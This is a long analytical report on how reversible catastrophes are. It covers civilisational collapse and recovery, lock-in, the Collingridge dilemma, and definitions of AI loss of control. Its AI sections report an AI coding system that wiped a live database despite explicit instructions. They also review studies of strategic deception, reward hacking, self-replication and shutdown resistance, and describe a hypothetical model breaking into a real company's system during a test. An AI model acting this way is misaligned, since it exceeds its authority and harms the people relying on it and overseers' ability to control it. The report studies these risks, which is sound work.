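Thorstad's models treat every existential catastrophe as extinction, which leaves out collapses that people survive. In 2020 the researcher Luisa Rodriguez examined whether such a collapse would lead to extinction within a generation. She judged extinction exceedingly unlikely if half the world's people died and the infrastructure survived, very unlikely if 90% died in something like a nuclear war, and fairly unlikely even if 99.99% died, leaving 800,000 survivors. She thought extinction would become more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

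The main reason for this optimism is that survivors would live in many scattered groups, and humanity might need only one of them to succeed. If eight million survivors form 800 groups of 10,000, and each group independently has a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them die out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. Rodriguez states that the calculation assumes independence, and the result depends heavily on that assumption. Adding just a 2% chance of a disease or climate collapse that kills every group makes extinction more than 60 times as likely.

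The evidence about individual groups is mixed. Stocks of food and goods would give survivors time to learn new skills, and one to two billion people already live by subsistence farming. But the well-equipped men of the Franklin Expedition died in the Arctic because they lacked the hunting techniques that the local Inuit used. Rodriguez acknowledges that the work is preliminary. The section on surviving without food, water and power systems took five to ten hours and drew on popular books, newspaper opinion pieces and interviews with experts. The analysis excludes a second catastrophe.

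In a companion draft, Rodriguez asked whether survivors would ever regain modern technology. Farming arose independently in several regions after the last ice age, so it would probably arise again. The industrial revolution happened only once, which may mean that it needed rare conditions, or only that trade spread it before another could start elsewhere. Some historians think ancient Rome and Song dynasty China came close to one, while others think Britain had an unusual combination of cheap coal, high wages and a culture of invention. Rodriguez's best guess is that suitable conditions would arise about once in 10,000 years if history ran again, and that leftover tools and books would make recovery much faster. The estimates of recovery time range from 100 to 33,000 years.

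Rodriguez puts the chance of recovery between 97% and 99.99%. These figures rest on a natural extinction risk of 1 in 870,000 a year, based on how long the genus *Homo* has existed. At that rate, humanity has a 99.99% chance of avoiding extinction over 100 years and about a 96% chance over 33,000 years, close to the bottom of the range. The percentages are therefore the chance that humanity survives long enough to recover, assuming that it will recover if it does. Rodriguez states this assumption, but it is hidden when someone repeats only "97%". If there is a 20% chance that some barrier makes rebuilding impossible, the chance of recovery can't exceed 80%.

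Rodriguez published the draft more than two years after writing it, and warned that parts of it were probably substantially wrong and that stagnation now seemed more likely, mainly because of climate change. Severe warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures might not return to today's levels for hundreds of thousands of years.

Survivors would also find fuel and ore harder to reach than their ancestors did. Rodriguez expects this to slow recovery, though abandoned buildings and machines would supply metal and serve as models to copy. The problem could get worse with each collapse. Suppose each civilisation has a 20% chance of reaching lasting safety before it collapses, and survivors have a 90% chance of rebuilding each time. Humanity would then have a 71% chance of eventually reaching safety. If the chance of rebuilding were instead 90% after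 the first collapse, 60% after the second, 30% after the third and zero after the fourth, humanity's chance of reaching safety would fall to 43%.

Writers also use "recovery" for anything from restarting industry to building a space programme that could settle other planets. A society might recover its factories but keep slaves to run them. Rodriguez found values and institutions much harder to reason about than tools or knowledge. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp point out that people who value equality or freedom may not consider a future without industry a failure. An estimate of recovery therefore needs to specify what people would recover.

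### Can anyone make a society permanent?

Many longtermists think extinction is the only event whose effects reliably last, because the effects of everything else fade over time. The philosopher William MacAskill disputes both parts of this view in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought.

MacAskill thinks that human extinction may not leave the Earth's part of the universe empty. He sees a better than even chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation if other mammals survived, and about a 50% chance that aliens would settle the region anyway. If both chances were exactly 50% and independent, there would be a 75% chance of another civilisation replacing ours. Assuming that civilisation was as good as ours, preventing human extinction would be worth 75% less than it first appears. These figures are rough guesses, but they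 illustrate how extinction could be an absorbing state for humans without being one for everything that analysts value.

Other outcomes may last longer than people expect. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman studied lock-in. AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that could do roughly any intellectual work a person can. MacAskill reports that they count a feature of society as locked in once uncertainty about its long-run outcome has fallen significantly. This definition doesn't require change to have become very hard, so it also covers a society that keeps changing within a narrow range. *What is lock-in* gives a stricter definition by Riedel, under which a single world authority run by an AGI must have values that never change.

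MacAskill prefers the term "path-dependence" to "lock-in", partly because "lock-in" suggests that nobody can escape. In many of the worrying cases, the people in power could change course but never choose to. Such a regime is reversible, yet it may last as long as one that nobody could overthrow.

Finnveden and colleagues describe how a dominant power might preserve a constitution. It would train an AGI to enforce the document and give it control of the police and army. It would also store copies of the AGI in many places, and reload the original from time to time to check that its successors still had the same goals. Keeping many copies protects against accidents in much the same way as having scattered groups of survivors. If ten copies each had a 1% chance of being destroyed in a year, and operators replaced any that were lost, the chance of losing all ten in one year would be one in 10²⁰.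 This again assumes that the copies fail independently, but they would all share any flaw in the original, and a war could destroy them all.

MacAskill adds several other ways in which advanced technology could stop the usual causes of change:

- Rulers might live indefinitely, or leave behind digital copies of themselves.
- People might choose the values of new beings, including AI systems and perhaps their own children, so a new generation would no longer bring new ideas.
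- Some people might alter their own minds so that they could never doubt a religion or a political party.
- Once a society had made every important invention, no new technology would upset the existing order.
- A world government would have no foreign rivals. If defence became much easier than attack, for instance between distant star systems, many separate powers might each keep their territory forever.

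A government could make its rule permanent in stages. If it was secure for 10 years, it could use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". With a 10% chance of losing power in every stage, the government would have a 35% chance of lasting through ten stages, or 10,230 years, but would eventually fall. If the chance started at 10% and halved at each stage, the government would have an 81% chance of lasting forever. The same arithmetic makes lasting safety possible, and a world stable enough to keep existential risk low for a million years could also be stable enough to keep a bad regime in power.

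### The objection from history

Sceptics point out that societies have always changed, and that no empire or creed has kept its original form for even a small part of the periods in question. MacAskill replies with the example of a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always comes to rest.

The wheel example shows that long instability can end, but a wheel slows down because of friction, and the argument depends on history having an equivalent. MacAskill offers his list of technologies as that equivalent. Most of them do not exist, and a ruler who wanted to freeze society completely would have to stop every source of change at once. With five sources and an independent 90% chance of stopping each, the ruler would have a 59% chance of stopping them all.

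MacAskill's historical examples are clear evidence that rulers try to entrench their values, but some are weaker evidence that rulers succeed. Destroying a set of beliefs seems easier than making one last. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, that killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. Mary I of England burned Protestants and made people attend Catholic Mass, but a few years later Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass.

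MacAskill's main claim is more modest than permanent rule. The United States or China might dominate the world after advanced AI arrives, and which country did so first could affect how good the far future is even if the government later changed many times. MacAskill estimates that the variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely the possibilities are spread, will fall by about a third this century, mostly because of events other than extinction or a takeover by AI. No record of past societies could confirm such an estimate. Holden Karnofsky, who argues that this may be the most important century in history, lists lock-in as a weakness of that case in *Weak point in "most important century"* and calls the main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

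### Will later generations correct the mistakes?

People who fear that the future will be bad may doubt whether humanity's survival is worth protecting. According to the option-value argument, it is worth protecting because survivors can still learn what is good and change course, while extinction ends that chance. The same reasoning supports preserving the redwood forest.

Suppose that, if humanity survives, there is a 40% chance of a good future worth 100 and a 60% chance of a terrible one worth −100. Extinction is worth 0. Without correction, survival has an expected value of −20. If later generations would always notice a terrible future and reform it to at least a neutral level, the expected value is at least 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0 = 40. The ability to correct mistakes therefore adds at least 60 and makes a strong case for survival.

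But the people in power in a terrible future can correct it only if they recognise that it is terrible, want to improve it and are able to. If they correct only a quarter of the terrible futures, survival is worth 40 − 45 = −5. In this example, the argument succeeds only if they correct more than a third of them.

Correction is also least likely in the worst futures. A society that has made an honest mistake may listen to critics, but some of the worst futures would be terrible because of what their rulers want. MacAskill expects would-be world dictators to be unusually likely to have sadistic or psychopathic traits, and notes that they would never have to hear an opposing view. If they could also design their subjects, there might be nobody who wanted to revolt. The average chance of correction across all futures would then overstate the chance in the worst ones, because most successful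 corrections would happen in milder cases.

Bostrom partly anticipates this problem in his 2013 paper on existential risk. He recommends preserving humanity's ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it, and hopes for descendants who are both powerful and inclined to act wisely. On that reading, keeping this ability would require open debate, peaceful changes of government and a real chance of removing whoever is in charge, as well as survival. Defenders of prioritising survival can fairly add that extinction leaves no chance of human correction. This supports their view whenever the chance of correction if humanity survives is large enough to outweigh the harm in the futures that nobody corrects.

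Ord proposes that humanity should first reach existential security and then hold a "Long Reflection", in which people would discuss what kind of future they want. Cremer and Kemp object that people must make some of those choices before then. Anyone who sets out to avoid dystopias must first decide which societies count as dystopian, and different ways of reaching safety will close off different futures. Cremer and Kemp concede that almost everyone would want to avoid some outcomes, such as a nuclear winter. Their objection is therefore weaker against measures that only prevent extinction than against a programme to guide all of humanity to safety. They also ask who the "we" in such proposals would be.

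### What the word "unrecoverable" conceals

Cremer and Kemp argue that the field's vocabulary hides assumptions like these. The usual definitions of existential catastrophe don't specify how likely the loss is to be permanent, how much of humanity's potential must be lost, or what that potential is. Two analysts can therefore disagree about whether an event qualifies simply because they value different futures. Cremer and Kemp prefer Bostrom's explicit commitment to advanced technology in one respect, because readers can see it and reject it. They recommend studying extinction and global catastrophe separately from the ethical question of which futures are best.

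Cremer and Kemp also find a hidden assumption about control. Many writers in the field treat dangerous technologies as nearly impossible to stop, so they propose developing protective ones first instead of banning the dangerous ones. Cremer and Kemp cite weather modification as a counterexample. The United States used it in the Vietnam War, but a 1976 treaty banned its hostile use and seems to have curtailed research. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge a serious reply from defenders of the assumption, that military and economic competition may force countries to build whatever gives them a strong advantage. Analysts can check whether such incentives exist for each technology. In this case they may have been weak, because weather modification may have been less useful than other weapons.

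Some longtermists also object that the word "unrecoverable" sorts catastrophes into two categories, although the chance of eventually reaching a good and lasting future can take any value. Suppose that chance is 60% today. A collapse that lowers it to 5% sounds unrecoverable, and a major war that lowers it to 55% sounds recoverable. If the collapse has a 1% chance of happening this century and the war has a 20% chance, the collapse lowers the chance of a good future by 0.55 percentage points on average, and the war lowers it by 1. An analyst who studied only unrecoverable events would ignore the larger expected loss.

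Ord's framework partly meets this objection by including "risk factors", events that make an existential catastrophe more likely without being one. The war would count as one. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody understands societies well enough to separate direct risks from risk factors neatly. Greaves's definition partly resolves their complaint about vagueness, because it states what fraction of the future's expected value an event must destroy. It still sets a cutoff on a continuum, so an analyst who uses it should report how far below today's 60% each event would take us, as well as whether it crosses the cutoff.

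## Can a technology such as AI be corrected after its harms appear?

Governments banned the hostile use of weather modification in 1976, when few armed forces relied on it. Changing a technology is much harder once people have built their work and their cities around it. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem, which scholars call the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, "control has become costly and slow".

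Collingridge used the car as one of his examples. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, explains that in 1908 people could still have changed how they designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the problem of lead in petrol. Today the harms are well known, but changing course is slow and expensive.

How long people have to correct a mistake depends on how quickly they come to rely on the technology. Suppose a redesign would prevent $50 billion of harm no matter when it is made. It costs $1 billion at launch, and the cost doubles every two years as reliance grows. The redesign remains worthwhile for about 11 years. If the cost doubles every six months instead, people have less than three years to notice the harm and act.

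### Why change becomes expensive

A mature technology is usually connected to many others, so changing it means changing them too. A country that wants to replace petrol cars also has to replace filling stations, retrain mechanics and find another source of tax revenue. Collingridge called this entrenchment.

Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* describes other obstacles that Collingridge identified. Competing companies or countries may all try to improve the same design and stop looking for alternatives. Experts with a stake in a technology may dismiss criticism of it. Large projects such as nuclear power stations take years to build and need specialised infrastructure, so mistakes are slow and costly to correct.

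Forecasts can make matters worse. Planners who fear a power shortage build extra power stations. Consumers then get used to plentiful electricity and use more of it, which seems to confirm the forecast. Collingridge called this the hedging circle.

### Paying for decisions that are easy to correct

Collingridge thought it was hopeless to predict the harms of a new technology. He advised people to prepare for mistakes instead, by choosing decisions whose mistakes they can discover quickly and correct cheaply. For example, an electricity system with many small generators is easier to change than one with a few huge ones. When nobody knows what a correction would cost, options with low fixed costs are safer because people lose less if they abandon them.

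This flexibility costs money, because small generators give up economies of scale and somebody has to pay for monitoring. Croy objects that nobody can estimate the cost early on. If people in 1908 could not foresee that cars would pollute the air, they could not have estimated the cost of monitoring that pollution either. The mistakes might also turn out to be trivial, or the problem might be too urgent for a slower, more flexible approach. Croy therefore recommends that some, but not necessarily all, of the options under development should be easy to correct.

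The objection is strong if people know nothing about a technology, but that is rare. Even when they cannot predict how it will fail, they may know that some kinds of failure would be permanent. That is often enough to decide where flexibility is worth the trade-offs.

Genus and Stirling find that researchers often cite Collingridge's dilemma but engage little with the rest of his work. Genus and Stirling value the qualities he looked for in a technology, such as openness, flexibility and reversibility, because people can look for these today without forecasting outcomes. But they note that he did not explain how to decide whom a technology affects, or how those people could gain influence over powerful companies and experts. Small steps are also poorly suited to problems such as climate change, which call for fast, large-scale action.

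### Control that catches up

The dilemma has turned out to be less severe than its starkest form suggests. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, industrial democracies have managed many technological risks well since Collingridge wrote. Regulators tend to succeed when a new technology does harm in a familiar way, such as by emitting a known pollutant, or when they can build precautions into a small number of facilities, as with nuclear power. Control usually lags at first and then catches up. Tighter rules for American coal power stations, for example, helped reduce estimated annual deaths caused by their pollution from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010.

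Rules that come late do not help people who have already died. The article also warns that this pattern counts as success only if the environment does not collapse or suffer irreversible damage before people bring the technology under control. It lists risks from diffuse and weakly defined capabilities among the hardest to manage. AI fits this description because the same model can draft a letter, write software or operate a company's computers.

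### What counts as losing control of AI?

In writing on AI, loss of control usually means that AI systems operate outside anyone's effective control. Definitions differ on whether people must also be unable to regain control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compare several definitions and mention a useful test case, in which an AI coding system wiped a live database despite explicit instructions not to change anything.

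The broadest definitions of loss of control come from lawmakers. A code of practice under the European Union's AI Act covers any loss of the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes systems that behave contrary to their instructions. *Q&A* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, defines it more narrowly, as a model departing so far from its authorised limits that a human operator can no longer prevent or constrain the outcome.

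The International AI Safety Report, an expert review that about 30 governments support, defines loss of control even more narrowly. Its 2025 edition defined it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) changes the last condition, so that regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps the 2025 wording.

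| Definition | Is recovery part of it? | Does the wiped database count? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | No | Arguably |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | No | Yes |
| IST | Partly: the operator can no longer constrain the outcome | Only if the operator could not have stepped in |
| 2025 Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus | Yes: no clear path back | No |
| 2026 Safety Report | Yes: the way back is extremely costly or does not exist | No |

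The change of wording between the two Safety Reports matters because "impossible" is a claim about the world and needs much stronger evidence than "no clear path", which describes what people know. They may still find a path later. The newer wording also makes clear that a disaster can count even if people eventually recover from it.

An estimate of the chance of losing control means little without one of these definitions. Under the EU's definition, loss of control has arguably happened already. But the narrower definitions exclude every case that people corrected easily, so anyone who studied only the remaining cases would conclude that recovery is rarer than it is.

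Definitions also differ on how people lose control. The Singapore Consensus includes cases where people passively cede control, and Chin and colleagues add that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it.

### Severity and persistence

Stix and colleagues propose grading loss of control by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which means stopping both the AI system and the damaging process it has started. A *deviation* causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as with human extinction.

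Persistence is a judgement about reversibility only in the limited sense of whether an ongoing harm can be stopped. Stix and colleagues compare this to stopping a row of dominoes in mid-fall without standing the fallen ones back up. An accident that killed a million people in an hour and then ended would have low persistence, although the deaths are permanent, so an analyst who read "low persistence" as "reversible" would badly misjudge it.

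To see which outcomes researchers have in mind, Stix and colleagues searched 130 works and found 40 scenarios of losing control. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic cost, and four of those were human extinction. They converted the costs to a logarithmic scale:

score = 100 × log(cost in dollars) / log(550 trillion)

A loss of $1.4 billion scores 62. That amount is the highest economic threshold US agencies have used to identify a national-level event, adjusted for inflation. A loss of $550 trillion scores 100.

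Stix and colleagues could not estimate persistence separately, so they gave each scenario the same score for persistence as for severity. Their graph therefore cannot show a severe failure that ends within a day. It makes severe failures look hard to stop because the method assumes they are. They disclose this choice in a footnote, which should accompany any reproduction of the graph, and invite others to find a better measure.

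Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of the same work, predicts that society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which at least one AI system has enough capability and access for a single malfunction to cause a bounded or strict loss of control. It considers a loss of control likely eventually unless people maintain successful countermeasures, because every change to the system or its uses brings another chance of one.

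That conclusion would not follow if the hazard rate fell over time. If the annual risk starts at 2% and shrinks by a tenth every year, the total risk never exceeds about 18%, however long society stays vulnerable.

### Three positions on correction

**Failures will be noticed and repaired.** In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to take decades, because organisations change slowly. They also doubt that anyone would give an AI system important powers before it had proved reliable in less important work, so most failures would happen while the stakes were low, and people could learn from them. They recommend building resilience so that society can absorb failures.

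This position assumes that failures are visible, that behaviour in low-stakes work is a good guide to behaviour in high-stakes work, and that somebody has the power, incentive and time to make repairs. The 2026 Safety Report finds that Americans have taken up AI faster than they took up personal computers or the internet, and that the share of US workers using it rose from 30% to 46% between December 2024 and mid-2025. But entrenchment comes from relying on AI for tasks like running a power grid, not from asking a chatbot for help, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow organisations is stronger for that kind of use.

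**People may get no second attempt after the first serious AI failure.** Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue this in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Engineers can test AI systems that are too weak to overpower humanity, but those tests may not reveal how a system strong enough to do so would behave. They compare the problem to launching a space probe, which nobody can reach to repair.

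Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls such scenarios "decisive" and writes that they assume three things. A single superintelligent system with the wrong goals causes the disaster, its connections to the world's infrastructure let the damage spread quickly, and nothing counteracts the damage strongly enough to slow it. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument also requires the change from weak to strong systems to be so sharp that earlier failures teach people too little.

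These two positions differ largely on the first serious failure. Suppose there are ten such failures, and people learn enough from each to halve the chance that the next one is unrecoverable. If that chance is 1% for the first failure, the chance that at least one of the ten is unrecoverable is about 2%. If it is 50% for the first, the total is 71%, even though people learn just as well. Evidence that companies fix their mistakes therefore does not settle the argument, because the risk also depends on how bad the first serious mistake could be.

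**Control may erode without any single failure.** Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI supplies most of what these institutions need, they have less reason to serve people, who gradually lose influence with no accident to investigate. The argument assumes that AI can replace most human contributions, that institutions would care much less about people they did not need, and that people would not use their remaining influence to stop the process in time.

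Kasirzadeh's related "accumulative" hypothesis does end in a collapse. In a thought experiment set in 2040, manipulation, surveillance, job losses and other harms have weakened institutions for years. An AI-driven cyberattack on power grids in three continents then sets off economic crashes, riots and wars. Kasirzadeh assumes that the earlier harms reinforce one another and reduce society's ability to correct itself.

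One objection is that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is much more interconnected, citing the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread worldwide, but most economies recovered from it, so it does little to show that the damage would be permanent.

Risk calculations can easily omit the gradual loss of human influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides existential risk from AI into permanent losses that occur along with a catastrophe and those that occur without one. For example, if there is a 5% chance of a catastrophe and a 10% chance that it proves permanent, the risk from catastrophes is 0.5%. Adding a 2% chance that people permanently lose their influence without a catastrophe brings the total to 2.5%, so an analyst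 who counted only catastrophes would miss four-fifths of the risk.

### Can people always switch the system off?

A common reply to these worries is that computers have off switches, and Sienicki and Sienicki agree that switching off a model works well when it runs on known hardware. But an off switch can be relied on only if people can identify the danger in time, the danger is confined to machines they can reach, and stopping those machines will not create a greater hazard. Switching off a system also does not undo what it has already done. If it has sent out false instructions, people and other programs may go on following them.

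The greater hazard can come from dependence, because the more people depend on a system, the more evidence they need before they stop it, so they tend to act later. Suppose an AI system runs a country's freight, and an alarm indicates that it is about to do $200 billion of damage. If switching it off costs $20 billion, this is worthwhile on average only if the alarm is at least 10% likely to be right. If human dispatchers can take over, reducing the cost to $2 billion, a 1% likelihood is enough.

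Backup skills can also fade. The 2026 Safety Report describes a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of using it. The decline is modest and comes from one study, but an organisation might not notice such a loss until it needed the skill.

Problems are also hard to detect, because tests can miss behaviour that appears only in use, and systems may act faster than people can check. In an experiment with 2,784 people, also described in the Safety Report, participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people don't need to understand a problem before intervening. Automatic limits can stop a system on a warning sign alone, much as stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast.

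*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) considers what to do when an off switch is not enough to stop an AI system. Responders would first contain the system by cutting off the data centres, networks or power it needs. They would then have to remove the threat before restoring services, because a hostile system might have left dormant copies elsewhere. At the extreme, Gruetzemacher would accept catastrophic damage from shutting down critical infrastructure to prevent an existential outcome.

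Gruetzemacher also argues that preparation can turn some "impossible" recoveries into "extremely costly" ones. For example, power station operators could install physical shutdown controls that no software can override. If so, whether a loss of control is irreversible depends partly on what people build beforehand, so analysts should state which preparations their estimates assume.

The framework leaves out detection, although it assumes that the response can work even when detection is poor. It also classes gradual loss of human influence as an accident that calls for automatic circuit breakers. These are a poor fit because they need a clear signal to trip them, and a gradual loss may never produce one.

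### Publishing a model's weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which largely determine how it behaves. A company that runs a model on its own computers can change or withdraw it. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can download them, run the model and train it further, including to remove its safeguards. The company cannot recall the copies others have downloaded. In 2023 Meta gave selected researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within about a week somebody had posted them online.

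Publishing a model's weights therefore fails Bergen's first condition for a reversible technology, that society must be able to stop using it. Publishing can still be the right choice, because it lets independent researchers examine the model and means users don't have to depend on one company. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting powerful models to a few companies creates single points of failure and makes society less resilient.

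A company can sometimes learn more before it makes an irrevocable choice. Suppose publishing a model now brings benefits worth 10, with a 5% chance of harm worth 100. Publication is then worth 10 − 5 = 5 on average. Alternatively, the company could offer the model on its own computers for six months, which reduces the benefits of publishing to 8 but gives an 80% chance of discovering the danger if there is one. Ignoring any benefits from a model that it decides not to publish, waiting is worth

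0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × 0.2 × (8 − 100) ≈ 6.7

Waiting is better in this example as long as the trial would catch at least 44% of dangerous models. But the trial shows only how people misuse a model that still has its safeguards, which may reveal little about what they would do after removing them. A rival might also publish a similar model during the six months. The world would then gain little time from the delay, even though the company had kept control of its own model.

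### How good is the evidence?

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 recent studies for eight properties that could help an AI system escape control, such as deceiving people strategically, copying itself without help, and resisting shutdown. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study measured the right property, covered it fully, and was likely to apply outside the laboratory. They settled disagreements by majority vote.

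They concluded that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible". This is a judgement about the quality and direction of the evidence, and does not mean that the risk is small. The results varied between properties:

| Property | Judgement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | Seven assessments, but often in artificial settings |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | Weakly plausible | Two studies agree, but the behaviour was uncommon |
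| Situational awareness (knowing what it is and what situation it is in) | Weakly implausible | The most rigorous study found against it |
| Autonomous replication | Speculative | Two studies point in opposite directions |

The other four properties, including self-preservation, were also weakly plausible. The judgement on situational awareness depends on how strictly the reviewers score the studies. It becomes "highly implausible" under stricter scoring and could become "weakly plausible" under more generous scoring.

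No study did well on whether its results would apply in the real world. Uuk and colleagues think this may be unavoidable for the most dangerous properties, because a fully realistic test of whether an AI system can escape would risk letting it escape. The studies also cover only models available up to mid-2025, and newer models are considerably more capable.

The review bears mainly on the first two positions. It excludes cases in which people hand over control passively, so it neither supports nor undermines Kulveit and colleagues' position. It examines whether AI systems might escape control but leaves open whether people could regain it. Regaining control depends as much on backups, skills and institutions as on the AI.

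### Tests that are assumed to be isolated

Developers test dangerous abilities in closed environments so that a failure cannot hurt anyone outside. In a hypothetical case, a company tests whether its model can break into computer systems. The testers tell the model that it is in a simulation, but a mistake in the setup has left the environment connected to the internet. The model then breaks into a real company's system as if that system were part of the exercise.

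This test is safe only if its environment is isolated, and it is not. Even if such mistakes are rare, they matter when a company runs many tests. Suppose 1% of test environments are accidentally connected to the internet, and a model in a connected environment has a 20% chance of breaking into a real system. A company that runs 1,000 tests should then expect two real break-ins, while an analyst who assumes the environments are isolated would expect none.

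The false premise also weakens a second safeguard, the model's own restraint. A model that might hold back from attacking a real company has less reason to hold back after its testers have told it that nothing is real. An analyst who treats the isolation and the model's restraint as independent protections will therefore underestimate the risk.

Such a break-in would arguably count as a loss of control under the EU's definition, but Stix and colleagues would call it a deviation if the company could easily contain it. It would not contradict the 2026 Safety Report's judgement that current systems pose no immediate risk of loss of control, because the report defines that as a case where recovery is extremely costly or impossible. Researchers would learn something from it about behaviour outside the laboratory, where the studies in Uuk and colleagues' review are weakest. But it would not in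 itself be evidence of deception or an attempt to escape.

If the company found the problem and corrected its procedures, Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly count the incident as an example of people correcting a failure. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that the same mistake with a much stronger system might leave nobody able to correct anything. The incident alone could not settle which view was right. In either case, testers can check whether the test environment is isolated by trying to reach an outside system from it before they put a model in it.

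## Why are these assumptions overlooked, and which techniques bring them out?

Testers can quickly find out whether a test environment is isolated, but only if they think to check. Psychology experiments help explain why people miss premises about reversibility and control. Intelligence analysts, military planners and safety engineers have developed techniques for finding hidden premises of all kinds but have done much less to test whether the techniques work.

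### Expecting a harm to fall with its cause

People often expect a harm to shrink as soon as they reduce its cause. Sterman and Booth Sweeney found this belief among graduate students at MIT (*Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change*, 2007). In one version of their task, students saw a graph of atmospheric carbon dioxide rising and then levelling off, and had to sketch the emissions that would produce this pattern.

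Carbon dioxide builds up in the air, like water in a bath, whenever emissions exceed what oceans and plants remove. Emissions were then about twice removal, so this example uses 10 units a year for emissions and 5 for removal. A 30% cut lowers emissions to 7 units, but the amount in the air still grows by 2 units a year. If emissions instead fall by 0.2 units every year and removal stays at 5, the amount in the air keeps rising for 25 years after emissions start to fall.

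In a 2008 article in *Science*, Sterman reported that 84% of 212 students drew emissions patterns that were impossible by simple accounting, although most had trained in science, engineering or mathematics. Most thought the amount of CO2 in the atmosphere could level off while emissions stayed above removal, and many drew emissions with the same shape as the CO2 graph they had seen. People make similar errors outside climate. In 2009 Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman found them when they asked educated adults about the number of people in a shop, given how many entered and left each minute.

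The mistake amounts to a hidden assumption of reversibility. Surveys at the time showed that most Americans considered climate change a serious risk but thought deep emissions cuts could wait for more evidence. Sterman and Booth Sweeney argue that this wait-and-see policy rests on the false assumption that people could quickly reverse climate change once it became harmful. Their experiment shows that technical training is not enough to prevent the mistake. It does not show that the mistake causes support for waiting, since people may also prefer delay because cuts are expensive.

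### Do people overestimate their control?

The best-known evidence that they do comes from Langer's *The Illusion of Control* (1975), which defines the illusion as expecting to succeed more often than the objective odds warrant. *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) describes two of the experiments. In one, office workers bought $1 lottery tickets with pictures of football players on them. The 27 who had chosen their own ticket wanted an average of $8.67 to sell it back, while the 26 who had received one from the experimenter wanted $1.96.

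In the other experiment, some people learned their three lottery numbers over several days and others learned them all at once. Langer then offered to exchange their tickets for ones in a lottery with clearly better odds. Of those who had learned their numbers gradually, 64% kept the original ticket, compared with 32% of the rest.

Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) point out that these results have other explanations. People may have liked the player on their ticket, or expected to feel terrible if they gave up a ticket they had chosen and it won. Neither explanation requires people to think their ticket was more likely to win. Klusowski and colleagues ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants to test whether choosing produces that belief.

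In the first nine experiments, choosing one's own numbers had no detectable effect. For example, when people rated how likely they felt they were to win on a nine-point scale, those who picked their own numbers averaged 5.49 and those who received random ones averaged 5.45. The standardised difference, *d*, was 0.02, and researchers usually consider even 0.2 small. A later experiment checked that this kind of measure could detect a real advantage. When all the numbers had equal odds, both groups bet 18 cents on average. When some numbers had better odds, choosers bet an average of 25 cents and the others 20, a *d* of 0.31.

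An effect did appear when participants estimated the chance that a prize was in their box. With three identical boxes, choosers gave their own box an average of 35.6% and non-choosers gave theirs 32.1%, a *d* of 0.29. But 76% of participants gave the correct odds, and beliefs that people held before choosing can explain the difference. Suppose one person in ten thinks the middle box has a 60% chance of winning, and everyone else gives each box a third. If people choose, that one in ten takes the middle box, and the average estimate for one's own box is 0.9 × 33.3 + 0.1 × 60 = 36%. If the boxes are assigned at random, the average is 33.3%, so choosers look more confident even though choosing has not changed anyone's beliefs.

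Klusowski and colleagues therefore measured beliefs before and after the choice, and concluded that choosing reflects an illusion that some people already have. Monson, James and colleagues (2024), in *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?*, repeated the last experiment with 3,064 people. The boxes were given unequal odds by 22.0% of people who had chosen a box, 22.2% of people who had been given one, and 20.7% of people who answered before choosing or being given one. Superstitious people and those with more severe gambling problems were more likely to make this error.

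Clark and Wohl accept that choosing changes very little, but defend part of Langer's account. People play their children's birthdays in a lottery because they already think those numbers are special, and choice may be one of several things that strengthen such a belief. The newer experiments are much larger and better controlled. They are good evidence that choosing alone does not create a feeling of control, but they do not show that people judge their control accurately.

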